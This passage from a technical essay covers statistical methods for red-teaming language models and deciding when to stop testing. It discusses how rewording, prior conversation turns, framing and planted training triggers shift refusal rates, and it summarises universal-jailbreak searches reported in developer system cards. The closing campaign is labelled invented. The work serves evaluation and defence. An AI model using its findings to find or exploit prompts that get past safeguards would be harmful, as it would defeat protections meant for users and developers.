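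For prompts this close together, a small L therefore doesn't hold on these models, but the outcomes may still be correlated. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) offers a rough test of this. Heverin took about 65 requests that two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, had refused, and tried 25 variants of each. GPT-4o gave at least partial help on 4.4% of the variants and GPT-4.1 on 5.3%. If these failures had been spread randomly, 67% of the requests to GPT-4o and 74% of those to GPT-4.1 would have had at least one. The actual shares were 28% and 32%, with about four failures per affected request. A failure on one variant therefore makes failure on the others more likely, though the models still refuse most of them. These numbers are approximate because some variants asked for something different from the original request.

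A rougher kernel, with a jump near zero like the one in the pilot study, can represent this pattern. To estimate the size of the jump, the evaluator needs to test several wordings of each request.

### Forecasting the worst unseen prompt

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast how bad the worst of n new prompts would be. If F is the share of tested prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, then

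chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ = 1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of tested prompts have a harm probability above 0.1, a hundred new prompts drawn the same way have a 63% chance of including at least one above 0.1.

They pooled all 7,725 rewrites and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. The forecasts from the evaluation set matched the deployment set well. But a random split puts about seven or eight rewrites of each request in the evaluation set, and the chance that all 309 requests had rewrites in both sets is about 96%. So the test shows that the method can make forecasts for new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set, which is easier than making them for new requests.

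The difference could be large. Suppose only three of the 309 requests have rewrites that often fail. With the random split, the evaluation set almost certainly contains rewrites of all three. If all the rewrites of a request were kept on the same side of the split, there would be a 34% chance that the evaluation set contained none of the three, in which case the forecast would miss the risk completely.

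### Larger models

The models in these experiments are small and do not reason at length before answering. There is less evidence about how rewording affects larger models. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests about sensitive topics, each phrased three ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 treated all phrasings of a request alike 87–89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 75% of the time.

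Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused 40% to 60% of the time, and concluded that models switch sharply between refusing and complying. But a request with three phrasings can only have a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so hardly any request could have been in that range.

Chance may also explain some of the disagreement between phrasings, because most phrasings got only one response. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the effect of chance by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models without changing the wording. With five random responses per request at a temperature of 1.0, a common setting, between 13% and 24% of requests got more than one verdict. Even under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% did, partly because of hardware rounding differences and partly because of the judge. A study of rewording therefore needs repeated responses to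 each version, as the pilot study did.

An evaluator who can't see a model's weights can also estimate rare outcomes another way. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model produce excessively long outputs. They started with 1,000 artificial prompts and kept the 10% with the longest outputs. For GPT-5.4, these outputs were at least 3,706 tokens (word fragments) long. They then made 900 small variations on these prompts, keeping only variants whose outputs were still at least that long. About 13% of the prompts in the resulting set produced 20,000 tokens or more, so the overall probability was 0.1 × 0.13, or about 1.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same procedure needed more rounds and gave a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

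These probabilities apply only to the strings of text the researchers generated. On open models, a different way of generating the strings changed the estimate by up to a hundredfold. The method also works well only if small variations on a prompt with a long output often produce long outputs too. Harm scores are harder to use than output lengths because all 1,000 starting prompts may score 0, which leaves no worst tenth to build on.

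### Opposite meanings close together

Two prompts that an encoder places close together sometimes behave differently because the encoder missed a difference that matters. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Negating the sentence left it closer to the original (cosine similarity 0.98) than adding two words that barely changed its meaning (0.96).

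This happens with more than one encoder. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), a different encoder rated a correct answer and its negation as the second most similar of the pairs compared. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that these similarities mainly reflect topic, and proposes a way to make embeddings more sensitive to negation.

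A sentence and its negation can require a very large L, like the adult and infant questions about paracetamol. The correlation between outcomes and distance can also fail, because the negated sentence is nearer to the original than the near-copy is, yet behaves differently. A rougher kernel can't fix this, since at any length-scale a kernel based on distance gives the negated sentence a higher correlation with the original than it gives the near-copy. More responses to the same prompts would only confirm that their outcomes differ. The evaluator needs a better distance measure, such as one that adds attributes to the embedding.

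The right attributes to add depend on what the model responds to. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for explanations of the same topic. The models then always complied with 263 of them. An encoder that mainly reflects topic would probably put the two versions close together, but a label for whether the request asks for usable material would separate them. Such labels are imperfect. One pair of models agreed on this label for 92% of 2,490 prompts, but another pair agreed on only 76% of a smaller set of borderline requests.

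Framing can matter more than topic. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to produce fallacious arguments about various claims and framed the request in several ways. The refusal rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 correlated at 0.68, mostly because the two models reacted to the same framings, not because they objected to the same claims. Every other pair of models correlated below 0.13. Including framing as a prompt attribute may therefore help. Another model's results may also help, but only if that model reacts to prompts in a similar way.

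### Typos, spacing and format

Models also react to changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. For each type of change, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy that any one change caused, in percentage points, averaged over the tests.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning |
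|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Symbols or blank lines around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, typos and similar changes did far more damage than paraphrases, even though a typo changes only a few characters and a paraphrase may change nearly every word. Edit distance would therefore be a poor guide to how similarly the model responds to two prompts. Both types of change mattered for GPT-5, so a distance measure that works for one model may not work for another.

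Longer reasoning gave little protection. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, it answered more questions correctly, but three of the most damaging changes still lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without step-by-step reasoning.

Some earlier reports of sensitivity to wording resulted from how the answers were scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models the same questions using 12 templates. On a school science test, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under a rigid automatic scoring method. When a judge model that could recognise a correct answer in any format did the scoring, accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

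Even so, when human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the science questions, the template affected whether the answer was judged correct for 14% of them. Across all six tests in the study, with one model per test, the figure was 27%. These models used greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. A stable average can therefore hide some answers becoming wrong while others become right.

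The failure rate of a whole prompt family may therefore stay stable when the prompts are reworded, even if the results for single prompts change. Similar prompts still have correlated outcomes, but tiny edits can produce large jumps, so a strict Lipschitz bound fails. A rougher kernel can allow for the jumps. Extra tests help more if the evaluator spreads them over different wordings, since a hundred responses to one wording don't measure how the model reacts to a typo. All of these experiments measured accuracy, and jumps in harm may be larger or smaller.

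### What self-attention guarantees

A theorem about self-attention, which language models use to process text, appears to rule out any Lipschitz bound. Self-attention turns each word's vector, or list of numbers, into a weighted average of the vectors for the words in the text, with weights that depend on the products of those vectors.

A simple case shows how a small change can grow. Suppose each vector has only one entry, and a word with value q attends to two other words with values R and −R. Their weights are proportional to exp(qR) and exp(−qR), so the weighted average is

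output = R × tanh(qR)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The output has its steepest slope at q = 0, where the slope is R². If q changes from 0 to 0.01, the output changes by 0.01 when R is 1, by about 1 when R is 10, and by about 76 when R is 100. No single L covers every possible R. But if R can't exceed 10, an L of 100 is enough.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention has no Lipschitz bound if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real models have a finite set of possible inputs, so those inputs are bounded. For bounded inputs, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a bound that grows with the square root of the text's length, so attention can be 10 times as sensitive on a text 100 times longer. On real text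 in two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, sensitivity grew more slowly, rising about 3 times for a text 100 times longer, but specially constructed inputs reached the square-root rate.

These bounds are of little use to a red-teamer. Each covers a single step of the computation, and the limits for successive steps multiply. If each of 32 layers could double a difference, the whole model could multiply it by more than 4 billion. The bounds also apply to distances between the model's internal vectors, not between the embeddings an evaluator uses to compare prompts. A finite set of prompts always has some Lipschitz bound if no two prompts are at distance 0, because L can be the steepest slope between any pair. The evaluator needs to know whether that L is small, and neither the theorem nor the bounds establish whether it is.

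How the model picks its words has a more practical effect on smoothness. Under greedy decoding, a tiny internal change can reverse the order of two almost equally probable words and turn a refusal into an answer. With random sampling, the same change only slightly alters the chance of each word, so the harm probability changes continuously with the model's internal vectors. Estimating that probability from many random responses avoids the abrupt changes seen with greedy decoding, but it doesn't make L small.

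### Planted triggers

Someone who tampers with a model's training can make it behave normally unless the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Adding the trigger to a prompt can change its harm probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1 while hardly moving its embedding. Nearby prompts without the trigger are then a poor guide to the harm probability of the prompt with it, and no small L can bound the difference. Prompts that contain the trigger still behave much like each other.

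More samples of ordinary prompts don't help, because they never contain the trigger. Searching for it quickly becomes too expensive. If the trigger is one of 50,000 words, trying each word once at seven cents costs $3,500. If it is a sequence of two such words, there are 2.5 billion possibilities, which would cost $175 million to try. Using a rougher kernel correctly increases the uncertainty about untested prompts, but it doesn't help locate the trigger. A distance measure can include the trigger as an attribute only after someone has found it. Thousands of clean results therefore can't rule out a trigger, and an evaluator who suspects tampering needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the training data or the model's internals.

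### Conversations that drift apart

In a conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the input for the second, so an early difference can grow. If each turn can double the distance between two conversations, two that start 0.001 apart can be about 1 apart after ten turns. Applying a Lipschitz bound at each turn then gives a constant L for the opening prompt that is 1,024 times the one for the last prompt. Agents that use tools can diverge faster, because an early command may change the files they read later.

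This instability appears even in ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), 15 models did 39% worse on average across six kinds of task when they received a task piece by piece instead of all at once. Models that made a wrong assumption early on usually didn't recover. The models lost much more consistency than ability. *SeDT* (2026) reports that performance in the best runs fell by only 16% in these experiments, while the gap between the best and worst runs grew by 112%.

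The problem also affects medical questions. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions. Spreading the answer options over several turns reduced accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions by up to 30% on average, and by as much as 65% in some models.

Even one earlier turn can change how a model responds to a request. In August 2026, Jordan tested nine commercial models on 60 requests for a critical opinion about a type of institution, such as which institution of that type is the worst. Asking a harmless factual question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. An evaluator who puts several tests into one conversation could therefore record refusals that would not occur in separate conversations.

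Jordan also began some conversations with a more extreme version of the request, which the models usually refused. Claude Opus 5 then complied with the milder version 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when that was the first message. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also complied less often, although it comes from the same developer as Opus 5. Correlations borrowed from other models worked better than embeddings in an earlier comparison, but using them here could predict a change in the wrong direction. On refused requests drawn from public safety tests, however, most of which asked for usable material, Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points and no model's rose significantly.

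Two identical user messages are at distance 0 but can still get different treatment, because the response also depends on the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that users may not see. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through its API without a system prompt.

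A better distance measure would compare the whole input, including the system prompt and all earlier turns, so that it could distinguish cases where the final message is the same but the history differs. The final outcome would still not be predictable from the opening message, because conversations with identical openings can diverge by chance. A rougher kernel can only represent that uncertainty. To measure it, the evaluator has to run whole conversations repeatedly. At seven cents a turn, 20 runs of a ten-turn conversation cost $14, compared with $1.40 for 20 single responses. Saving the conversation after nine turns and resampling only the tenth is cheaper, but this estimates the harm probability only for that particular history, not how often users would reach it.

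## Stopping rules that do not rely on similarity

Engineers can judge a whole bridge by testing a few critical points, because a physical structure responds continuously to load. In 1992 the computer scientist John Rushby argued that software testers can't do the same, since a program may treat two nearly identical inputs very differently. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, answers that statisticians have since developed tools that don't assume continuity. These tools depend on how the evaluator samples the tests rather than on similarity between prompts, so they still work when a pilot study finds too little similarity to rely on.

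Böhme also describes a security company whose automated testing tool helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much testing was enough or how much risk could remain, so each tester decided from experience when to stop.

### No failures in a random sample

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random, tries each once and sees no failures. If a share p of such tests fail, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

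(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n is −ln(0.05), rounded from 2.996. After 3,000 clean prompts, the limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would still produce 1,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests, which would cost $210,000 at seven cents each or $12 million at the pharmacist's $4. The method still works after a few failures, but the limit rises to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two.

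The formula assumes the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches a share t of them, the limit becomes 3/(tn). Using the classifier that missed 21 of 48 real failures as the judge would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.18%.

The prompts must also be independent draws. An evaluator could reach 3,000 by writing 25 versions of each of 120 requests, but different wordings of one request tend to produce the same result. If they always did, the sample would count as only 120 prompts and the limit would be 2.5%. The count also restarts from zero if the developer changes the model after a failure.

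### Counting the kinds of failure seen once

A team that repairs failures wants to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. Ecologists face a similar problem when they sample a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software by treating each test as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

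The simplest of these methods is the Good–Turing estimate of the residual risk:

residual risk ≈ number of failure types seen exactly once / number of tests

If 2,000 tests reveal 12 failure types that each appear once, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new type is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. Types that appeared more than once don't enter the formula. The estimate works because a test removed at random from the 2,000 can stand in for the next test. It reveals a type that the other 1,999 missed only if that type appeared exactly once, which is true of 12 of the 2,000 tests. This reasoning requires no assumption about how many types exist or how common each one is.

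The number of types seen exactly twice helps to forecast what more testing would find. If f₁ types appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimated number of undiscovered types is

f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂)

With 12 types seen once and 6 seen twice, f₀ is 144/12 = 12. Böhme's extrapolation formulas then predict that another 2,000 tests would reveal about 7.6 new types and lower the residual risk to about 0.22%. At seven cents each, those tests would cost $140, or about $18 per new type. If a pharmacist read every answer, each new type would cost about $1,050. For a repair team, the p in the c/p rule is the chance of finding a *new* fault, which these forecasts provide.

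The estimate can depend entirely on what the evaluator counts as a type. The 50 questions about medicines produced two wrong doses. If these count as two types, the estimated residual risk is 2/50, or 4%. If they count as one type seen twice, no type appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero.

The estimate is also zero if the tests find no failures, which is too optimistic. Böhme avoids this by counting harmless kinds of behaviour as species too. A first failure would be a new species, so the chance of a failure is at most the chance of a new species. This limit can be loose. If 40 kinds of harmless answer each appear exactly once in 2,000 clean tests, the limit is 2%, whereas the 3/n rule gives 0.15%.

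A test that reveals several new things at once causes a different error. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a program's first run reaches 23 parts of its code, so Good–Turing puts the chance of reaching something new at 23/1, or 2,300%. The paper's correction counts the tests that contain at least one item seen only once, instead of counting the items. If five of the evaluator's 12 types came from one long conversation and the other seven from separate ones, only eight tests contain one of these types, and the estimate falls from 0.6% to 0.4%.

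In experiments on eight real programs, the corrected estimate's typical error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. For SQLite, a widely used database, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. A tester using the corrected estimate would have stopped about 20 minutes later. Good–Turing's estimate was still above that threshold when the experiment ended after 24 hours.

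### When the search learns from its finds

Good–Turing assumes that the evaluator draws every test the same way. Most automated attacks violate this assumption because they keep the prompts that succeeded and alter them further. Greybox fuzzing, the equivalent method in software testing, keeps the inputs that reached new code and generates variations on them.

Suppose the first 1,900 tests of a campaign find no failures. The search then finds a promising style of attack, and the last 100 tests reveal ten new failure types, each seen once. Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next test reveals a new type as 10/2,000, or 0.5%. But the next test will use the new style, so the chance is probably nearer 10%. The 1,900 early tests lower the estimate even though the search no longer chooses prompts that way. Altering successful prompts can also produce repeats of known failures, which reduces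 the number of types seen once, and therefore the estimate, even if many types remain undiscovered.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that the standard estimates were substantially too low, and that a tester who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

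*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, makes some progress in correcting the bias. The method takes short stretches of a campaign, within which the search changes little, and shuffles the results so that they resemble a random sample. It then calculates an estimate for each stretch and extends the trend to forecast how quickly the search will reach new code. On four of five programs, the forecasts had errors at least ten times smaller than those of a standard method.

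Estimating the current risk is still difficult. When Lee and Böhme compared three estimates designed for greybox fuzzing, one was at least 100 times too low on all eight programs. The other two were typically about 70 and 33 times too high, and the smaller error came from Lee and Böhme's own correction. An estimate that is 33 times too high errs on the side of more testing, but it could keep a campaign running long after it should have stopped.

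Another proposal is to wait until the number of types seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, because the bias should have mostly faded by then. The mathematical argument for this covers only the case where all types are equally common. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the proposal on real programs and on artificial ones whose reachable code is known in advance.

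All this work concerns ordinary software, where a tool can record exactly which parts of the code each input reaches. Language models have no obvious equivalent. For now, evaluators should estimate residual risk only from randomly drawn tests, not adaptive ones.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Random sampling gives an upper bound on the average failure rate, but a developer may also want to know how likely the worst prompt is to produce a harmful response once millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this from the harm probabilities of a few hundred prompts. Even if none of them produced a harmful response, some probably came closer than others, and the pattern among the closest can indicate how the highest harm probability changes as the number of prompts grows.

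The method has four steps:

1. Draw prompts at random and estimate the harm probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in a million, and convert the score back to a probability.

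The straight line has a simple consequence. If we write the harm probability of the worst prompt as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by the same factor. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, one prompt in 100 has a harm probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast continues like this:

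| Number of prompts | Exponent | Harm probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, allows three general shapes for the tail of a distribution, and the method assumes the one called Gumbel. Jones and colleagues justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve during training and partly by the results.

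They tested it with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, using 100,000 generated prompts for each. The main experiments covered four Claude models, two of them base models. To save compute, they mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's word probabilities instead of sampling responses. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

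On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Given the average error, the other 28% must have missed by more than a hundredfold on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

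A smaller experiment came closer to real red-teaming. It sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no prompt in the sample had a harm probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this three times out of four and would have falsely reassured an evaluator the fourth time. At seven cents a response, sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts costs $7,000, though the kind of importance sampling Angell and colleagues used could reduce this.

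The same forecasts can help decide which search to pay for. Jones and colleagues considered a red-teamer who could buy many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one, and who had to predict which purchase would contain the worst prompt. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

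Ten prompts determine the line, so an unlucky sample can tilt it badly. The method also can't predict failures that follow a different pattern from the ones in the sample, such as those caused by a planted trigger, which would not affect the scores of ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three powers of ten, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six.

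### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool called optstop that ends an evaluation once a model's average score is known precisely enough. After each batch of results, it calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the average with a stated probability, by default 97%. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. The tool applies this rule to repeated tries of one prompt and to groups of prompts. As AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains, it can also stop when the interval stops shrinking, because more data would then add little.

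Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Nearly every setting had 200 questions with ten tries each. He ran all the planned trials and recorded where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a largest change of 0.022. None of the nine settings measured harmful behaviour.

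The rule can stop early for a fairly safe model. A simple version for a single group, which initially assumes that every failure rate is equally likely, needs only 68 tests without a failure to make the interval narrower than 5 percentage points. The interval then runs from 0 to just under 5%, so the model could still fail almost 50,000 times in a million uses.

Pilditch added a safeguard for rare events, which need more caution. When measured performance is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In the simple version, this raises the number of clean tests needed to stop from 68 to 348 and lowers the top of the interval to 1%. The main experiments never triggered the safeguard because their lowest score was about 5%.

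A separate test on artificial data, with a true success rate of 0.65% and 2,000 available trials, did trigger the safeguard. Without it, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But for this test Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply below 10%, not the default 1%. With the default setting, the run would probably have stopped at 120 trials, because the 2.7% estimate was above 1%.

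A red-teamer also has to record harmful answers as 1 and safe ones as 0. Pilditch designed the safeguard to detect abilities that a model shows only occasionally, so it protects rare *successes*. If an evaluator records safe answers as 1 instead, the average will be near 100% and the safeguard will never apply. Even with the right scoring, the statistical model for yes-or-no scores keeps each prompt's failure rate at or above 0.25%, so its estimate for a group can't fall below 2,500 failures per million uses.

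The intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations with moderately varied questions, intervals that should have contained the true average 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. The method also requires questions to be asked in random order, and Pilditch warns that choosing them adaptively can make its stopping decisions invalid. An evaluator therefore shouldn't apply it to results from a search guided by reservation values.

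An evaluator can also know the average failure rate precisely and still miss a prompt that always fails. The average is 0.5% whether each of 200 prompts fails 0.5% of the time or one always fails and the other 199 never do. Stopping early makes the evaluator more likely to miss that one prompt. The run with the largest saving in Pilditch's experiments stopped after trying 54 of its 200 questions. If one of 200 prompts were catastrophic, a random selection of 54 would miss it 73% of the time.

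### What each rule can justify

These rules answer different questions, so an evaluator can't simply choose the one that stops first.

| Rule | What the evaluator needs | What stopping justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation values | The cost, severity and odds of each test | More tests would cost more than they are worth |
| 3/n limit | A random sample with no failures | The average failure rate is probably below 3/n |
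| Good–Turing | Random tests, and a way to sort failures into types | The next test is unlikely to reveal a new type |
| Extreme-value forecast | Harm probabilities for hundreds of random prompts, with a regular tail | The worst of many more prompts will probably be no worse than forecast |
| optstop | Randomly ordered tests and a target width | More tests would hardly change the average |

Only reservation values account for the cost of a test and the value of finding a failure. An evaluator who doesn't know the odds could use the 3/n limit in place of them, and keep testing until the next test wouldn't be worth its cost even at a failure rate of 3/n. If finding a failure is worth s and a test costs c, this takes 3s/c clean tests, for a total cost of 3s. With failures worth $1,000 and tests at $4, the evaluator would spend $3,000 on 750 tests to become 95% confident that looking for a failure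 isn't worthwhile. Weitzman's rule avoids this expense only by assuming that the evaluator already knows the odds.

The four rules based on random tests apply to prompts drawn the way the evaluator drew them. Users will send a different mix, but if no prompt is more than k times as common in real use as in the tests, the true failure rate is at most k times the rate in the tests. The same holds for the chance of meeting a new failure type. Suppose the evaluator spreads 3,000 prompts evenly over ten topics and finds no failures, but 90% of users' questions are about one of those topics, medicines. That topic is nine times as common in use as in testing, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, provided that the mix of questions within each topic is the same as in the tests.

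For the extreme-value forecast, a factor of k acts like multiplying the number of prompts by up to k. In the example above, a k of 10 would make a deployment of 100,000 prompts equivalent to one of a million, and raise the forecast for the worst prompt from 1 in 60 to 1 in 15. With optstop, a change in users can leave the evaluator with a precise estimate of the wrong average.

Attackers are harder to allow for, because they look for prompts that a random sample would almost never include, and no realistic value of k accounts for this. Even an attacker who draws prompts the same way the evaluator did can keep drawing until one succeeds. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the first success takes 1,000 tries on average, which would cost $70 at seven cents each.

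A search guided by reservation values resembles an attack more closely, since it tries the most promising prompts first. It can find a failure without data on how often users send each prompt, although the failure's severity may depend on that frequency. But an attacker may have a different list of prompts, better odds or more to gain. If a success is worth $100,000 to the attacker and finding the failure is worth $1,000 to the evaluator, the attacker has reason to continue long after the evaluator has correctly stopped.

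## Running a campaign and reporting why it stopped

In 2026 the leading AI developers published fairly precise figures for how much red-teaming they did, but few reasons for stopping where they did. Their accounts show what an evaluator would have to add to justify stopping.

### How evaluators decide now

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to comply with many different prohibited requests. The search used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and repairs reduced that to 0%. Four private firms also tested the model for over a month. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected more testing to find similar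 ones. AISI could see the safeguards' reasoning, which real attackers can't, but the result still suggests that a long search is poor evidence that few jailbreaks remain.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 200,000 hours for one part of the automated search. That search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI fixed. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI keeps testing after release, so the release date doesn't mark the end of its search.

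Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports testing effort in hours and prompts. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts. Anthropic's own automated attacker had 400 calls to the model per attempt and eight runs per model. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate failures. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had not produced a working attack by itself in any of them, although four ended in a working attack with help from a weaker model. The number of failures could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 11, depending on what counts as a failure.

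Sometimes a campaign stops because the time allotted for testing runs out. AISI built a jailbreak for the earlier Claude Fable 5 within a few hours and extended it to multi-step tasks after about two days. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, quotes AISI as calling these "interim results from a compressed testing window" and warning that the time taken to get them doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are.

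None of these campaigns used reservation values, and the system cards give no reason for stopping at 74 hours or 700,000. Pilditch's review of related research mentions Pandora's box only as a way to decide how many responses to generate, not when to end an evaluation. The closest thing to a reservation value is in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, which reports the cost of finding one universal jailbreak. This cost, the c/p in the reservation formula, ranges from $58 for the weakest model to more than $14,000 for the two strongest, in which FAR.AI found none. An evaluator who values such a find at $10,000 could therefore stop testing the two strongest models. However, FAR.AI calls the clean result "not a certificate of safety", and its figures assume an attacker who makes little effort.

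### When a fixed budget hides the answer

Most tests of AI agents limit how many tokens an agent may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that these limits can make an agent look less capable than it is. About 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks went unsolved unless models could use at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. In a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget of less than 30 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first.

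Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let current frontier models reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human about 14 hours, up from about 2. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested six models on five benchmarks, warns that scores at a fixed budget may increasingly understate what models can do as they advance. On a test of health questions, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

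These experiments measured ability, but the same problem applies to red-teaming. A run that ends because the agent or the attacker used up its budget is unfinished, and an evaluator who records it as clean will underestimate the chance of failure. Missing 8% of failures would hardly change a reservation value, but those failures would come from the longest tasks, where the harm may be greatest. AISI now tests at several budgets and is working out how to tell when a larger budget would no longer change the result.

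### An invented campaign: ranking the families

The campaign from here on, including all its results, is invented. An evaluator has up to 2,000 tests to find the worst failure in a new version of a chat model. The developer will use that failure to decide whether to delay the release.

Each test sends one prompt 20 times and counts as a failure if a person confirms at least one harmful response. The 20 responses cost $1.40 in total. An automated judge flags about three responses in every 20 tests, and a person checks each flagged response for $4, so a test costs $2 on average. This price is realistic even for some agents. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each.

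| Family | Value of finding a failure | Chance that a test finds one | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with scams | $5,000 | 2% | $4,900 |
| Medicines | $1,800 | 2% | $1,700 |
| Home addresses | $600 | 2% | $500 |
| Insults | $20 | 2% | −$1.60 |

Assuming equal chances keeps the arithmetic short, but the chances differ between real families. In the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says that getting past one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. An evaluator who used either figure for both would be wrong about one of them by a factor of about 30.

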